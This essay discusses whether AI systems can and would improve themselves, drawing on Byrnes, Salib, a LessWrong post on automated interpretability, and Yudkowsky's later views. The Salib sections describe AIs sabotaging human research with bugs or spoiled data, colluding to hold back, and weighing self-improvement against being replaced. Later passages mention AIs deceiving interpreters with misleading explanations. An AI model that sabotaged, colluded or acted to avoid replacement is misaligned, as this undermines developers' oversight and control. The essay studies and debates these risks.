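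How long it waits depends on the training code, which an AI can read. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm that produced it can master Go too. So if an AI working inside a data center found an algorithm that learned from much less data, that algorithm would probably work on other tasks as well. Each later model could then be cheaper and quicker to train, which would shorten the loop.

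This is the best reply to the argument from slow training, because the AI would be working on the most readable part of the system and could try its ideas on small models first. It still depends on small experiments predicting what happens in large ones, which they don't always do. When Claude agents found a much better way for a weak model to supervise a strong one, their result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

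### A simpler kind of AI

Both sides of this argument assume that AI will keep being built roughly as it is now. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a much simpler and more powerful learning algorithm.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for.

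Byrnes guesses that an AI of this type could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a few weeks of training. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would make it superintelligent, and that the whole change would take at most two years. But *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years of research, most of it done by AI.

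A formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows how the two forecasts differ:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

In *AI 2027*, improving AI gets steadily harder, but AIs do so much of the research that progress still speeds up. Byrnes expects improving AI to be easy, so progress would be sudden even without AI help. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI doing AI research, because an AI that was good at research would already be good at everything else, and the dangerous step would already have happened.

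A compact learning algorithm would not necessarily produce a readable mind. The cortex is an example, since the genome is short but nobody can read what an adult has learned from the connections between their neurons. Byrnes does not say that his future AI could read itself, and his forecast doesn't need it to. He also admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, so his low estimates of the computing and effort required are guesses. To explain why people might have missed a simple algorithm for so long, he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be very hard to find and still look elegant afterward, and Byrnes thinks the same may be true of the algorithm.

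### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could keep its goals through many rewrites by proving each one correct, as engineers do with chip designs. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the aim as an agent that is willing to modify itself and very probably pursues the same goal afterward. Even an AI that can read itself perfectly faces the Löbian obstacle, because it cannot prove that everything its successor proves will be true. If an AI made of weights cannot find its own goals in them, it is stuck before it reaches this obstacle, because it has nothing exact to compare with its successor's goals.

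Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this gives an AI a good reason not to improve itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the usual argument that advanced AI endangers people and applies it to an AI and its successor. He says that words like "fear" can be read as metaphors, since all he needs is an AI that acts as if it had goals. His argument has five premises:

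1. An AI can be very capable and have almost any goals, so a successor need not share the goals of the AI that made it.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources, so a successor with different goals would be a dangerous rival.
3. Giving a successor the right goals is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI will understand this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can remove the danger.
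5. AIs that understand the danger can cooperate to hold back.

The claim that AIs would find it as hard as people do to control what a new AI values depends on opacity. Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips. The program that calculates the reward is ordinary code, so the AI can copy it and use it to train a successor. But the first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. The successor may discover that casting clips in molds earns more, and come to value casting. To the first AI, the successor is wasting metal. Copying the readable reward code did not copy the first AI's values, because those are spread across billions of weights.

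Trained systems do pick up goals this way. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a video game. Opening a chest used up one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. The researchers then put the AI in a game with twice as many keys as chests. Before it opened the last chest, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

An AI could avoid training by making exact copies of itself. But if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy will try to do the bending, and the copies will compete. Salib thinks such goals are likely because developers usually reward an AI only for what it does itself. He grants that faster hardware is safer for the AI, but the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and thinking much faster might change its priorities.

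Premise 4 orders the abilities by what each one requires. To see the danger, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a successor could have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it has to know this and also be better at machine learning than the best current researchers. Powerful successors with the right goals are rarer than powerful successors in general, so an AI looking for one with the right goals would probably find many without them first. Human experience fits this order. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can build better AI, and nobody knows how to give it reliably good goals.

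Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way", giving people time to solve the problem before the AIs did. If the order were wrong because goals were easier to get right than capabilities, that would also be good news, since people can already build better AI and so should soon be able to make it safe.

Such AIs could cooperate more easily because there would be few of them at first, and copies could predict each other's choices. They might sabotage human research by adding bugs to code or spoiling data. Salib also suggests that AIs could show each other their code to prove that they mean to hold back from self-improvement, though he notes in a footnote that this works only if the other AI can understand the code. Opacity therefore makes it harder for AIs to trust each other to hold back, even though it also gives each of them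 a reason to do so.

### How far that reluctance would go

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes essentially the same argument in a few paragraphs. The argument has some force against anyone who believes both that goals are very hard to pass on and that any clever AI would rush to improve itself, but it applies to fewer kinds of improvement than Salib's title suggests.

An AI could make small changes to its own weights and leave the rest alone. Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B's repetitive answers this way, and such a fix seems unlikely to give a model new aims. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* predicts that AIs will prefer gradual changes to radical ones. An AI could also test each edited version and keep a backup.

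Salib answered, in an online discussion of his paper, that a successor with different goals would not want to go back to the old version. This matters only if the successor gets to decide. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the original model kept its weights while it edited and tested a copy, and an AI that wanted to protect its goals could do the same.

Testing has limits, however. If an edited copy behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, the original can be 95% confident that the copy would misbehave in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations of the same kind, but it learns nothing about other kinds. For example, no number of tests in a game with more chests than keys would have shown that the AI valued keys. A copy that is smarter than the original might also recognize the tests and behave well until they were over. Small edits are therefore fairly safe one at a time, but an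 AI that made thousands of them could drift far from its original goals without noticing.

Many improvements don't change the weights, such as the better scaffolds in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Salib agreed in the same discussion that his argument covers only improvements that could change an AI's goals, and suggested that safer improvements would matter less. But the best scaffold in those experiments more than doubled the number of problems the same model could solve. A better scaffold still cannot turn a weak model into a superintelligent one.

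Some goals also don't depend on who pursues them. If an AI wants more bent metal and doesn't care who bends it, its copies are allies. Salib's reason for expecting self-centered goals is weak, because an AI can learn a general goal from rewards for its own actions, just as a child praised for tidying their room may come to like tidy rooms. This objection removes the conflict between exact copies, but not the conflict with a successor that has learned to value casting.

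Even an AI that takes the danger seriously may decide that waiting is worse. Let w be the chance that it survives and can pursue its goals if it does not improve itself, and s the chance that an improved successor would share its goals. If A is what the AI could achieve as it is and B is what such a successor could achieve, then improvement looks better when

s·B > w·A.

Suppose developers will probably replace the AI with a newer model, so that w is only 0.2. If the successor could achieve three times as much, the AI should take the risk even when s is 0.1, because 3 × 0.1 is 0.3, which is more than 0.2. This assumes that a successor with other goals would do the AI no further harm. Salib treats the likelihood that developers will stop running old models as a reason for AIs to slow down human research, but it is equally a reason for them to improve themselves quickly. A rival AI that cared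 less about its goals would add to the pressure, and caution would then mostly slow down the careful AIs.

The most practical objection is that AIs may have no say in whether they are improved. Developers decide when to train a new model, and AI systems now do much of the work because developers tell them to. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human level themselves. He also sets aside AI tools that have no concept of their own goals, because their work would not count as self-improvement in his sense. That exception may cover most of the work AI does on new models today. Progress has not leveled off since 2024, although AI has become much better at AI research. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because it is unclear whether current models have lasting goals to protect, and they could hardly stop the work if they did.

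### Turning a network back into readable code

Opacity might also be temporary. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 LessWrong post, warns that research on interpreting neural networks could give AI back the advantage that Yudkowsky first imagined. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much older GPT-2, and the post considers what would happen if a far more capable AI did the same to itself.

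In the post's scenario, the AI works out which algorithms its network uses and rewrites all or part of the network as ordinary code, which is easier to think about than weights. It can then improve the code by reasoning instead of through expensive training runs, so it avoids the delays that slow today's developers. This would also remove Salib's brake, because an AI that could read its own goals could copy them into a successor.

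The post's three most important assumptions are that networks can be turned into algorithms, that these algorithms are easier to understand than the weights, and that they run fast enough on available computers. The post calls the last one perhaps its shakiest, since graphics chips are already extremely good at multiplying matrices.

Later research supports the first two assumptions more for small networks than for large ones. One line of code could replace the clock network that Nanda and colleagues explained, but no one knows a short program for most of what a language model does. A readable version of a language model would also have to contain all of the model's knowledge of the world, and might be about as long as the weights. A critic of the idea added that general learning methods may be better than designed algorithms at most tasks, in which case an AI would gain little by converting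 itself.

As the post points out, the AI would not have to convert everything. It could leave its knowledge in the network and rewrite only the parts that plan and reason, if those parts are separate enough to take out. Researchers have not found such a separation in a large language model.

The post recommends that laboratories never let an AI look at its own weights, and that people use only narrow tools to study networks. Fan and colleagues have since let language models look at their own weights, but the results were modest and far from the post's scenario.

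One reader replied that people could use the same understanding to notice when an AI was forming bad goals. The post's author agreed that detecting deception would be valuable, but doubted that a network's goals are written anywhere in a form that people could find. The author hoped for enough understanding to catch a lie, but not enough for an AI to redesign itself.

Such a level may exist, because checking a model takes less understanding than rebuilding it. Anthropic's researchers could tell from a model's activations that it was about to misbehave, although they could not have rewritten the model as a program. So people might get much of the safety benefit first. They would lose part of that lead if they left the reading to AI. Byrnes warns that an AI with bad goals could give people impressive but wrong explanations. People can test an explanation of a network by using it to predict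 what the network will do, but they would have to test explanations faster than AIs produced them.

### Whether Yudkowsky's case still needs self-rewriting

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, self-improvement was Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting AI to become overwhelmingly powerful quickly. He began to rely on it less in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in a few days, by playing against itself, to play Go far better than any person. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years because people had found a better and simpler design. Yudkowsky wrote that sudden jumps evidently did not require an AI to improve itself.

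Soares went further in 2022, saying the big lesson of the previous decade was that people might stumble into building an AI that could do extremely dangerous things, such as designing advanced nanotechnology, before it could do much to improve itself. He did not think neural networks had refuted the old argument about self-improvement, and still thought it plausible that the first generally intelligent AIs would improve greatly by working on their own design.

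*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the same position. In its fictional story, an AI called Sable has the problem that Salib describes: it does not know how to make a smarter AI that shares its goals. Sable becomes dangerous before it solves this problem, so the problem does not protect anyone.

Opacity is now also part of the argument that AI will end up with alien values. *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's review of the book, points out that Yudkowsky already expected this outcome in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI. He then expected the values to change as the AI rewrote itself. The book says instead that developers grow AIs and cannot choose their values in the first place. To Collier, reaching the same conclusion from such different starting points suggests that the evidence has too little influence on it. Another explanation is that an AI can end up with the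 wrong goals in more than one way, and that the newer way needs fewer assumptions because it requires no rewriting.

Collier mainly complains that the book depends on a sudden jump in ability but hardly defends that assumption. The book argues that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligent AI safe, because they cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. If AI improves gradually, they can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems first. According to Collier, Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed, though she later said she had overstated the required jump. She still thinks the book needs a radical break between the first AI that could defeat humanity and everything before it.

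Yudkowsky is right that an AI could be dangerous without ever having rewritten itself. Developers could make it powerful enough by ordinary training, and its goals could be wrong from the start. But self-rewriting used to explain why AI would improve too suddenly for people to learn from weaker systems, and that claim now needs another explanation. Byrnes's simple algorithm would provide one, as would AI research speeding up enough to make years of progress in months. Without either, the remaining argument is that weaker AIs are too different from a superintelligent one for people to learn much from them, however slowly the stronger ones arrive.
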